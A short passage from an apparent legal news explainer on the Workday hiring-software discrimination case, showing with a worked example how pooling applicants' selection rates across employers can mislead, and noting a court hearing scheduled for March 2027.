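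The dispute over grouping matters because selection rates pooled across employers can be misleading. Suppose one employer interviews half its applicants from each group and another interviews a tenth. If 80 of 100 As and 20 of 100 Bs apply to the first employer, and the rest apply to the second, 42 As and 18 Bs get interviews. The Bs' selection rate is then 0.43 times the As', although neither employer treats the groups differently. Pooling can also hide a real disparity at one employer. But few applicants could afford to sue if each had to prove the software's effect separately.

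The court has not decided whether Workday's software discriminates. It will hear both of Workday's November requests on March 9, 2027.
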